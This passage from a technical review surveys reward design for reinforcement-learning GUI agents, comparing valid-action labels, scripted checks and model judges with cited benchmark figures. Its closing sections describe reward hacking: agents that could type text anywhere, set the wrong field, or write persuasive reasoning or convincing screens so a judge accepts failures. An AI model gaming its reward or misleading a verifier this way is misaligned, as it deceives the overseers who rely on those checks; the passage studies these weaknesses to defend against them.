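Wu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this concentration on one good output. A larger set of accepted answers lets the policy keep its preferred valid action instead of switching to the demonstrator's, but it doesn't preserve a fallback for when the preferred action is unavailable.

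### What do the extra labels cost?

Wu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model suggest five actions for each screen, removed duplicates and asked people to mark which were valid. Labelling 11,000 screens took about 120 hours, or 39 seconds per screen. At that rate, labelling the 40,000 steps that Yang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning would take about 440 hours, which is manageable for a company but a lot of work for a university group.

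This takes little work because people check suggestions rather than search for alternatives. If the larger model never suggests the keyboard shortcut, the shortcut still earns no credit. *MobiBench*'s annotators could add missing actions themselves, which should produce more complete sets but takes more work. Either way, the sets remain incomplete, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Testing with several valid actions

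The same labels can make tests on recorded screens more realistic. Im and colleagues scored one agent, built on GPT-4.1, in four ways on 105 AndroidWorld tasks:

| Scoring method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Recorded screens, one valid action per step | 16.18% |
| Recorded screens, several valid actions per step | 33.97% |
| Live phone, judged by a program | 30.63% |
| Live phone, judged by people | 32.27% |

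Accepting only one action per step halved the agent's measured success, while accepting several brought it close to human judgment. On all 508 tasks, a stronger setup of the same model had a measured success rate of 27.36% when one action was accepted per step and 42.72% when several were.

Im and colleagues report the close match as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. That figure appears to compare only the totals, since the gap of 1.70 points is 5.3% of 32.27. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent scored 47.91% on the recorded test but 17.36% according to human evaluators. On tasks with the simplest screens, its recorded score was slightly too low, at 41.86% compared with 46.51% from human evaluators.

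The cause of the overestimate also matters for training. After the agent chooses any valid action, the test moves to the next screen of the default recording and writes the default action into the history. Annotators tend to record short routes, so an agent that chooses a longer one gets credit without having to complete it. Wu and colleagues' reward has the same limitation. It can credit the agent for choosing the GitLab search bar, but the agent can't learn from it what to type there unless another recording contains that screen.

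### Carrying out the click

Yuan and colleagues avoid labels by defining a correct click as one with the same outcome as clicking the target. Their software hovers over a point, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It then stores the first of these results that applies:

1. The browser starts to open another page.
2. A new window appears.
3. The page sends a request that could change data.
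4. A dialog appears.
5. Something visible changes on the page.
6. Nothing happens.

The software records page changes and data-changing requests, then blocks them, so every click starts from the same state and clicking "Delete" doesn't delete anything. When it repeated clicks from a freshly loaded page, it recorded the same outcome 97.9% of the time on Gitea and 99.8% on the shop.

On the GitLab page, this method would accept the second link to the list of issues because it opens the same address as the side menu. It would reject the search bar, which leads somewhere else. The method therefore credits only actions that lead to the same result. That suits grounding, but it solves only part of the problem in multi-step work, where actions with different results can both advance the task.

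To test whether this improves training, Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,589 Gitea items, 313 of which had at least one equivalent element. One version rewarded only clicks inside the target's box, and another also rewarded clicks on equivalent elements. A third used the box reward with Yang and colleagues' KL penalty and SNGS. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages. The Gitea and shop columns count a click as correct if it has the right outcome, while the other columns require it to land inside the target's box.

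| Reward | Gitea, new layouts | Shop | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Box | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Outcome | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Box with KL penalty and SNGS | 84.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

Neither crediting equivalent clicks nor the KL penalty with SNGS made a consistent difference. On every test, the average for each was within half a point of the box reward's.

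Training each version only once could have supported either conclusion. On ScreenSpot-v2, the outcome reward beat the box reward by 1.42 points with one seed and lost by the same amount with another. Both differences passed a standard significance test (p = 0.03 and 0.02) because the test accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from training. The same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' single-run comparisons.

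### Was there anything left to improve?

The two rewards differ only on items with an equivalent element, so any benefit should appear there. In the Gitea test set, 96 items had several elements that fit the instruction and led to the same outcome. The base model already reached the right outcome on 92% of them, and every trained model did so on 100%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward had almost nothing left to improve on their test. They don't claim that such a reward can never help.

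The box reward didn't even teach the models to prefer the labelled copy, which the trained models chose only 27% to 29% of the time on these items. If two links have the same text and either could carry the label, the model has no feature that predicts which one the labeller chose. Reward errors on individual pages then average out across pages, as in the earlier example of demonstrators with mixed habits.

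Yuan and colleagues also tested Yang and colleagues' recipe with the wrong settings. They state that the original paper gives no values for the two SNGS parameters, and they set both to 0.5. But that paper's appendix lists 0.9 and 0.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model. With one match in a group of eight, the published settings multiply penalties by 0.96, whereas Yuan and colleagues' settings multiply them by 0.56. They therefore softened penalties much more than Yang and colleagues did at this model size. Since even that had little effect, the published settings would probably have even less effect on this task. The result is weak evidence about multi-step navigation, for which Yang and colleagues designed the recipe.

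### Asking a model to judge the step

A process reward model judges single steps, so it needs neither a recorded action nor a way to undo clicks. In *PRO-CUA*, He, Yang and colleagues use one to train web agents over ten rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with at most 20 steps per task.
2. The researchers keep the screens from attempts that the agent declared finished, whether or not it had succeeded.
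3. For each screen, the agent proposes a group of new actions, which nobody carries out.
4. The judge reads the task, the history and the proposed action, and sees a screenshot with the target marked. It predicts what the action would do and rules it correct or incorrect.
5. GRPO uses these verdicts as rewards of 1 and 0.

The agent thus trains on screens that follow its own mistakes, including those from failed attempts, which a matching reward can't score.

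To separate the judge's effect from that of the extra screens, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards on the same screens, all from successful attempts. They measured success on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on public websites.

| Training | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.5% |
| Matching reward | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6% |
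| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8% |
| Full method, including failed attempts | 42.4% |

On the same screens, the judges outperform matching by only about two points, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of that difference is due to chance. Adding the agent's failed attempts seems to matter more, with a gain of nearly six points.

Some of the two-point gain may come from the judge correcting false positives, not only from crediting valid alternatives. The matching reward in this experiment uses the agent's own executed actions as references. A successful attempt can include a pointless scroll, which the matching reward would reinforce and a judge might reject.

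Results on other sites were mixed. On Mind2Web-Live, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 34.7% with the full method and 27.8% with matching. On Online-Mind2Web, matching did slightly better, at 29.9% compared with 28.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model did better with the full method on all three benchmarks, though by only two points on Online-Mind2Web.

The two judges gave similar results despite differing in strictness. Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70% of actions on average, and GPT-5-mini about half. Because GRPO compares actions within a group, a lenient judge can still be useful if it favours the better ones.

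A judge can also reject valid alternatives. *PRO-CUA* instructs its judge to mark an action as incorrect if another would lead to a strictly better outcome. On the GitLab page, the judge might reject the search bar if it rates the side menu as quicker. Im and colleagues found a related problem when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own proposed actions before carrying them out. Only 53% of the actions it flagged were wrong, and its revisions corrected 80 mistakes but made 127 correct actions wrong.

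### How often do judges approve a wrong step?

False positives are the more serious risk, and comparing actions with one reliable recording largely avoids them. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a danger of judging steps in phone apps: the agent learns to exploit the judge's biases without making real progress.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 5,634 steps labelled by people, about 500 of them wrong. The paper reports what share of the wrong steps each judge caught and how many of its objections were justified. These figures let us estimate how often each judge rejected a correct step. Subtracting that rate from the share of wrong steps caught gives $J$, the measure of verifier quality used earlier.

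| Judging system and model | Wrong steps caught | Right steps rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3.0 Flash | 43.0% | 4% | 0.39 |
| SeekJudge, its own 9B model | 33.1% | 4% | 0.29 |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 3% | 0.28 |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6% | 1% | 0.12 |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 7% | 0.07 |

Even the best judge missed more than half of the wrong steps. Every value of $J$ is positive, so if the errors were random, training would still move in the right direction, only slowly. But a judge that approves a certain kind of wrong click on one screen will probably approve it on every screen where it appears. Such systematic false positives did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

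Wan and colleagues chose attempts whose outcome was hard to determine, so judges may do better on ordinary attempts. But their judges worked from records of completed attempts, while the judge in *PRO-CUA* has to predict the result of a click that is never executed, which should be harder.

*CUARewardBench* (2025) uses 346 decisive steps, including 164 wrong ones that annotators picked partly because they looked reasonable. Its best method requires several models and prompts to agree. Of the steps it approved, 81.7% were right, compared with 89.8% of the whole attempts it approved.

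*PRO-CUA*'s gains suggest that exploitation didn't overwhelm training in its ten rounds. However, GPT-5 judged whether the trained agents succeeded, and it may share blind spots with the models that supplied the rewards. Longer training would also give the policy more time to find those blind spots.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) gives the judge more context by scoring each action both separately and as part of a group of related actions. On GitLab, clicking the search bar, typing "login" and pressing Enter could form one group, which makes it easier to see what the first click was for. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* instead ties the reward to verifiable milestones, so the reward depends less on the judge's discretion.

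### Why did crediting alternatives matter in only one study?

Rewarding only a single action greatly reduced the performance of Wu and colleagues' desktop agent but did no measurable harm to Yuan and colleagues' grounding model. One difference is that desktop tasks take many steps, so small losses compound. If an OSWorld task needs 15 valid steps in a row and any invalid step causes failure, a success rate of 11.56% corresponds to 86.6% of steps being valid, and 6.56% to 83.4%. A drop of 3.2 percentage points in the share of valid steps would therefore explain the entire drop in success rate.

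But a loss that large should have been visible in the grounding study, where results from three seeds limit the difference between the rewards to about one point on new Gitea layouts. A loss of one point per step would lower success over 15 steps from 11.56% to about 9.7%, less than half of the drop. Compounding probably explains part of the drop, but the single-reference reward must also have caused a larger loss per step than it did in the grounding study.

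The kind of alternative could explain this. Duplicate links look alike and require the same type of action, so the model can hardly learn which copy is labelled correct. A toolbar icon and a keyboard shortcut are easy to tell apart, and a reward that always favours one can train the model to stop using the other. Wu and colleagues also generated their recordings with a single model, and its actions may vary less than those of many human demonstrators. And if their single-reference version used the same matching function as the full one, it gave a wrong click more credit than a valid shortcut.

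The effect of rewarding a single action also depends on the starting policy. Distillation had taught Wu and colleagues' model to use valid actions close to its own preferences, so rewarding one fixed action could discourage behavior that was already good. Their model trained by supervised fine-tuning had less of this behavior to lose, and it improved slightly. Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent, which also began with imitation, went from 13.0% to 21.7% on AndroidWorld with a single-action reward and no KL penalty. These results agree with the earlier GitLab calculation, in which valid actions became rarer only if the policy started with a strong preference for the unrecorded valid action.

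Model size is a weaker explanation, since the two models have 2 and 3 billion parameters. The training methods differ more. Yuan and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This may have limited how far the policy could move in 396 updates. A KL penalty probably isn't the reason, because Wu and colleagues set theirs to zero and Yuan and colleagues mention one only for Yang and colleagues' recipe. Separating the remaining explanations would require training one model on the same multi-step screens, with one valid action credited and with several, from both kinds of starting point and with several seeds for each combination.

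## How is a whole task graded when no program can check it?

*PRO-CUA* judges single steps, which means predicting what a click would do. A grader that runs after the attempt ends doesn't need to predict anything, but it has to find the result on the device and compare it with the instruction. Scripts can do this for some tasks. For the rest, researchers use an outcome reward model, which judges whether the whole attempt succeeded and may accept one that failed.

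### What a script can check

AndroidWorld and OSWorld come with a script for every task. When an attempt ends, the script reads the relevant files, settings or app data and returns 1 or 0. For a task on GitLab, a script could read the address of the open page.

These scripts take a lot of effort to write because someone has to work out, for each task, where the application stores the evidence and which results count as correct. AndroidWorld and OSWorld have fewer than 500 tasks between them, while a single training run can use thousands. The *HyMobileAgent* team avoided some of this work by building 34 imitation phone apps from 18 reusable components. The team controls the data in these apps, so rules can check the results of more than 34,000 tasks. Imitation apps also avoid the logins, text-message codes and identity checks that limited the team's live training to 30 real apps.

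Scripts also miss valid results, as Qian's audit showed. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, audited the attempts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made on 361 OSWorld tasks. Every attempt the scripts had accepted was a real success. But two annotators agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 rejected attempts had succeeded too, so the scripts missed about 14% of all successes. Three examples show why:

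- One task asks for Chrome's language to be changed to Korean. The agent did this with shell commands instead of the menus, and the script rejected it.
- Another asks the agent to rename a photo after the mountain it shows. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script's list had only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- A third asks for a new column in a table that has columns A and B. The agent used column D, and the script checked only column C.

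A script is therefore a partly verifiable reward as well, but for whole attempts instead of single actions.

### An attempt that fooled two judges

*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AndroidWorld attempt that shows what a grading model has to notice. The agent was asked to open a certain note and add "Hello, World!" to the top. It opened the right note but typed the phrase below an existing sentence about watering the plants, so the correct verdict is failure.

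The simplest outcome reward model reads a text history of the attempt and only the last few screenshots, since a long attempt may not fit in its context window. ZeroGUI judges the screenshots alone and takes a majority of several votes. In one example, it accepted a failed attempt, wrongly stating that a new phrase was on the first line. OS-Themis, which divides an attempt into milestones and checks each one, made the same mistake. The final screen showed the order of the lines, but both methods misread it.

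In other cases the judge doesn't see the evidence at all. Xiong and colleagues ran ZeroGUI on OGRBench, a set of 700 successful and 709 failed attempts on phones, desktops and websites. On average across eight judging models, it recognised 70.7% of the successes when given the last two screenshots and 84.9% when given the last ten. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded, was 84.9% in both cases.

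### Writing the criteria first

One remedy is to write down what success requires before looking at the attempt. *HyMobileAgent* prepares several criteria for each instruction, such as reaching the right page or making the intended change. A model checks each criterion separately and accepts the attempt only if it meets them all. *HyMobileAgent* reports that this was more accurate and more stable than asking for one overall verdict.

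Grading each criterion separately helps only if the grading model is much more reliable on narrow questions, or if failed attempts usually miss several criteria. Suppose a task has four criteria, and the model passes a satisfied criterion 95% of the time and an unsatisfied one 10% of the time. If its errors are independent and an attempt must pass all four checks, an attempt that misses one criterion is accepted 8.6% of the time, and a fully successful attempt only 81% of the time. A single overall verdict with the same error rates would accept 10% of failures and 95% of successes, which is better on balance.

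Criteria can also bring back the problem of rejecting valid alternatives. If a criterion requires the agent to open GitLab's list of issues, an attempt that finds the right issue through the search bar will fail.

Xiong and colleagues' system, AdaptRubric, builds its criteria in two stages. First, a model assigns the instruction to one of eight families, such as creating or editing something, deleting something, or sending a message. Each family has a fixed rubric that lists what to check and common pitfalls. The second stage adds zero to two checks specific to the instruction. Each added check must be based on a phrase in the instruction, which should stop the model from inventing requirements.

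For the note, the family rubric covers whether the edited item has the required properties, and the extra check covers whether the phrase comes before all other text. The judge correctly rejected the attempt when given both, but accepted it when given either one alone. Across OGRBench, one judging model scored 86.9% with both parts, about 85% with either part alone and 81.5% with neither.

AdaptRubric's headline accuracy of 86.7% is an average over eight judging models, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the smaller model that Xiong and colleagues used in training, scored 84.0%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO on MobileWorld, a set of live phone tasks, and changed only the judge. The table gives the results and each judge's error rates on OGRBench, calculated from the precision and recall reported with Qwen3-VL-8B. DigiRL is a simpler judge that also saw ten screenshots in this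 test.

| Judge | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | MobileWorld success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 19.7% |
| DigiRL | 10% | 33% | 23.1% |
| ZeroGUI | 18% | 15% | 22.2% |
| OS-Themis | 30% | 13% | 22.2% |
| AdaptRubric | 14% | 18% | 23.9% |

The training experiment is too small to show which judge is best. Training with AdaptRubric gained 4.23 points, or about five of 117 tasks, which is one task more than training with DigiRL. DigiRL accepts a third of failures and OS-Themis rejects almost a third of successes, yet the agents trained with them finished within a task of each other. Xiong and colleagues also developed their rubrics from attempts on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, so neither the phone part of OGRBench nor the training test is entirely new to AdaptRubric.

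AdaptRubric's advantage is clearer when the judge picks among finished attempts. On 113 AndroidWorld tasks, Xiong and colleagues checked up to seven attempts per task and kept the first one the judge accepted. Compared with a random choice, AdaptRubric raised success by 11.9 points and OS-Themis by 2.2. Their false-positive rates were almost equal, at 11.2% and 10.8%, but OS-Themis did worse because it rejected more good attempts. Its reported accuracy implies that it rejected more than a third of them, compared with about an eighth for AdaptRubric.

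### Looking inside the environment

Reading the screenshots more carefully doesn't help when they don't contain the evidence. If an agent types into a document and never saves it, the last screenshot may look the same as if it had. Active verifiers therefore go back into the environment after the attempt to check whether the task was done.

ProRe, an early system of this kind, uses a general-purpose model to choose what to check and a GUI agent to carry out the checks. It then compares what the attempt seems to show with what the agent found. Cui and colleagues criticise this split because the general-purpose model has no direct access to the attempt or the environment and can generate checks that make no sense.

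Their own system, VAGEN, gives both jobs to one model and tells it to start with the cheapest evidence:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and stops if the answer is clear.
2. If not, it chooses earlier screenshots to inspect.
3. If those don't settle the question, it operates the computer itself, by clicking through the interface or running shell commands and Python code.

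The first stage should be enough for the note if the model reads the lines in the right order. If it's unsure, it can reopen the note. On a desktop, it could print the first line of the file, which is much harder to misread than a screenshot.

Cui and colleagues used the corrected human labels to compare judges on OSWorld attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker open model. Every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The middle column is calculated from the reported precision and the number of successes.

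| Judge | Claude's successes rejected | Claude's failures accepted | Weaker agent's successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, final screenshot | 27% | 23% | 47% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 11% | 24% | 23% |
| ProRe | 9% | 19% | 18% |
| VAGEN | 5% | 11% | 10% |

Showing the judge more of the attempt reduced false negatives but not false positives, while letting it inspect the environment reduced both. When Cui and colleagues removed the tools that act on the environment, VAGEN's agreement with the scripts on Claude's attempts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

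VAGEN's precision in judging Claude's attempts is also higher when measured against these human labels (94.0%) than against OSWorld's scripts (79.2%), because many of its apparent false positives were successes that the scripts had marked as failures.

The weaker model was trained with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each, once with each judge supplying the reward. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe. The improvement over the untrained model is large, but VAGEN's lead over ProRe is about 14 of 361 tasks. Chance variation in one such score is around nine tasks, so confirming the lead would take repeated runs.

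VAGEN is also expensive. It uses about 15 steps to check each of the weaker model's attempts, so grading all 96,000 would take around 1.5 million steps by a large commercial model.

### Learning what to check and when to stop

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to make active checks more efficient by training the verifier. A small model called the Judge reads the agent's actions and recent screenshots, writes three to five criteria, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It accepts the attempt if all are satisfied and rejects it if any is violated. Otherwise it sends the unresolved criteria to the Probe, a GUI agent that looks for evidence in the live environment. The Probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps, and it is instructed not to finish or repair the task.

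The Judge can save the Probe many steps by choosing a good check. For a task that requires notes on every slide, GPT-5.4 in the Judge's role asked for a comparison of all the slides, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. The trained Judge asked the Probe to find a slide without notes, so the check could end at the first one, which would prove failure. In another task, the Judge had to verify that a presentation setting was off. The Probe found the setting in two steps when the Judge told it which menu to open, but without the menu's name it took nine steps and never found the setting.

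The Judge first learns from about 1,270 examples by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, whose final verdicts matched OSWorld's scripts. It then practises on new attempts and receives these rewards:

| Verdict | Without using the Probe | After using the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when stopping pays. Let $q$ be the chance that an immediate verdict is correct and $q'$ the chance that a verdict after probing is correct. Stopping earns $q - 0.7(1-q) = 1.7q - 0.7$ on average, and probing earns $0.7q' - 0.3(1-q') = q' - 0.3$. The Judge should therefore stop when

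$$q > \frac{q' + 0.4}{1.7}$$

If probing would make the verdict 90% reliable, the Judge should stop once its confidence exceeds 76%. The schedule penalizes giving no verdict more than giving a wrong one, so the Judge should guess after its last check. It also penalizes accepting a failure exactly as much as rejecting a success, although the two errors can affect the trained agent differently.

Training the Judge with GRPO would require several verifications of the same final state. Wang and colleagues argue that this is impractical, because repeating the agent's clicks may not recreate that state and the Probe's own actions can change it. They instead verify each attempt once and use REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the average over a batch of different attempts.

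They measure accuracy as agreement with the benchmarks' scripts. For this test they kept only attempts that gave the same outcome in six replays.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with two examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| 4B model, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| 4B model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
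| 1B model, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Training helped the 4B model most on OSWorld, the only benchmark it trained on. The improvement also transferred to phones, but the gain on websites was 1.25 points, or five verdicts out of 400. The trained Judge used 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4. Without the Probe, the trained Judge scored 74.1% on OSWorld, so the live evidence adds about eight points.

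Errors in the scripts also limit how often a correct judge can agree with them. In Cui and colleagues' audit, the scripts mislabelled 34 of 361 attempts, so a perfect judge would have agreed with them only 91% of the time. Training on the scripts' verdicts can even teach the Judge to reject valid results that the scripts wrongly rejected.

### Did the better verifier train a better agent?

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks with different judges and measured the share of 280 tasks that it solved in at least one of four attempts. This share was 43.9% before training, 45.4% after training with ZeroGUI, 45.7% with the untrained Judge and 47.1% with the trained one. The full gain is nine tasks, four of which come from training the Judge. On the 74 tasks that span several applications, which the agent hadn't trained on, the gain was 5.4 points, or four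 tasks.

In the logs from this training run, the trained Judge agreed with the scripts on 81.4% of attempts, compared with 77.8% for the untrained one, and its false-negative rate fell from 10.0% to 4.6%. Another 0.4% of verdicts were unresolved. False negatives and unresolved verdicts together can therefore explain at most 5.0 of the 18.6 points of disagreement. On at least 13.6% of all attempts, then, the Judge accepted a result that the script rejected. Some of these were probably real successes that the script missed, but the rest were failures that earned a full reward.

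The same calculation for the untrained Judge gives at least 10.3%. So the improvement came mostly from recognising more successes, and false positives may not have fallen at all.

The Judge also tried to use the Probe in only 4.3% of cases during this run. VeriCUA graded nearly all attempts from the agent's actions and screenshots, as a passive judge would. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what live inspection adds to training.

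### Crediting steps within an attempt

All of these judges give a sparse reward, one verdict for the whole attempt. *StainFlow* adds rewards for single steps by tracking the items a task mentions, such as a file or a phrase, throughout the attempt. When a model detects an item on the screen, the item's score equals the model's confidence. When the item is out of sight, its score is multiplied at each step by 0.5, or by 0.8 for lasting items such as the open app. A phrase detected with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.45 one step after it disappears and 0.23 after two.

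High or changing scores mark possible turning points. For each one, the method collects other steps that involve the same items, even if they are far apart, and a model decides whether the step made new progress. On desktops and phones, the linked steps typically spanned more than ten steps, so a judge that sees only the neighbouring screens would miss some of them. The reward for step $t$ is then

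$$\hat r_t = 0.4\,p_t + 0.6\,k_t$$

where $p_t$ is the weighted average of the scores and $k_t$ is 1 for a confirmed turning point and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the method tracks two equally important items in the note attempt, the note and the phrase. When the agent opens the note, one of the two is visible, so $p_t$ is 0.5. If the model confirms this as progress, the reward is 0.8. When the agent types the phrase in the wrong place, both items are visible. If the model overlooks the position, as ZeroGUI and OS-Themis did, this step earns the maximum reward of 1.0 even though it ruined the attempt.

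*StainFlow* limits this risk by still using the script's grade for the whole attempt. Each step's advantage is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage plus half of a similar advantage computed from the step rewards. If half the attempts in a group succeed, the ordinary advantage is −1 for every step of a failed attempt. A step reward two standard deviations above average adds +1, which cancels the −1. A step wrongly identified as a turning point can therefore avoid the penalty, but it can't easily get a large positive advantage when the attempt fails.

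An 8-billion-parameter agent completed 48.3% of AndroidWorld tasks before training and 54.3% after training on the script's verdict alone. Adding *StainFlow*'s step rewards raised this to 60.3% with a 9-billion-parameter verifier and 62.3% with a 27-billion-parameter one. Step rewards based on OS-Themis gave 58.6% and 60.3%, about two tasks fewer each time. Step rewards therefore seem useful, but the evidence for choosing *StainFlow* over OS-Themis is weak. The training tasks also came from the same templates as the test tasks, with different details filled in.

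*StainFlow* can also judge whole attempts, and its accuracy on OGRBench depends heavily on the model it uses. Its reported precision and recall imply that it accepts 13% of failures and rejects 11% of successes with Gemini 3 Flash. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it accepts 29% of failures and rejects 8% of successes. Comparisons between papers are risky because a difference in setup can matter more than the difference between two methods. For ZeroGUI with Qwen3-VL-8B on OGRBench, *StainFlow* reports an accuracy of 77.0%, while Xiong and colleagues report 83.3%.

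### What happens when a judge accepts a failure?

A group with no match to the recording gives the policy no information about which action to choose, but a judge's mistake can train it to act wrongly. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the judge accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and GRPO reinforces every step in it.

This is most likely on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed. On MobileWorld, Xiong and colleagues' agent started with a success rate of 19.7%. If their judge made errors there at the same rates as on OGRBench, it would have accepted 17% of all attempts correctly and 14% wrongly. Almost half of the accepted attempts would have been failures, although the judge has a precision of 83% on a benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures. At a success rate of 5%, about 80% of accepted attempts would be failures.

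Training can still work under these conditions because $J$ remains positive. Reinforcing a failed attempt also isn't entirely harmful, since the attempt may contain many good steps. As in mathematics, systematic false positives are the greater danger.

The note attempt suggests that an agent could learn to earn its reward by typing the requested words anywhere, if the judge checks only that they are visible. In a similar example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent asked to set the line length to 50 in VS Code, a code editor, entered 50 in a related setting instead. Other judges accepted this because they checked the number but not which setting it belonged to.

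Neither agent had trained against the judges it fooled, so these results document weaknesses that a policy could exploit but don't show a policy learning to exploit them. The clearest cases of learned exploitation are still the mathematics experiments described earlier. Training in the interface experiments may have been too short or too constrained to produce one. Cui and colleagues made one pass through their tasks, and Xiong and colleagues made two. Both teams, and Wang and colleagues, used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, ten times the value that Yang and colleagues used for most of their models. None of the three teams compared this with training without a penalty, so its effect is unknown.

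The agent can also influence the verdict through what it writes. When Cui and colleagues gave a judge the weaker agent's text as well as its screenshots, the judge's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.3%, which they attribute to false statements in the agent's reasoning. That agent wasn't trying to persuade the judge, but reinforcement learning could favour persuasive text. VAGEN therefore removes the agent's plans and keeps only a summary of what it saw and did. Wang and colleagues instruct their Judge not to treat words such as "Done" or "saved" in the action history as evidence.

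Checking the real state of the device is a stronger defence, because persuasive text doesn't change a file. But it helps only when the verifier runs the check. An agent could learn to produce final screens so convincing that the Judge never calls the Probe, and VeriCUA's reward encourages the Judge to skip the Probe when its confidence is high.

Developers could detect this kind of exploitation by comparing the judge's verdicts with the results of scripts throughout training, as Wang and colleagues did. If the judge accepts more and more attempts while the scripts do not, the agent has probably found a weakness in the judge. For tasks without scripts, someone has to inspect a sample of accepted attempts by hand.
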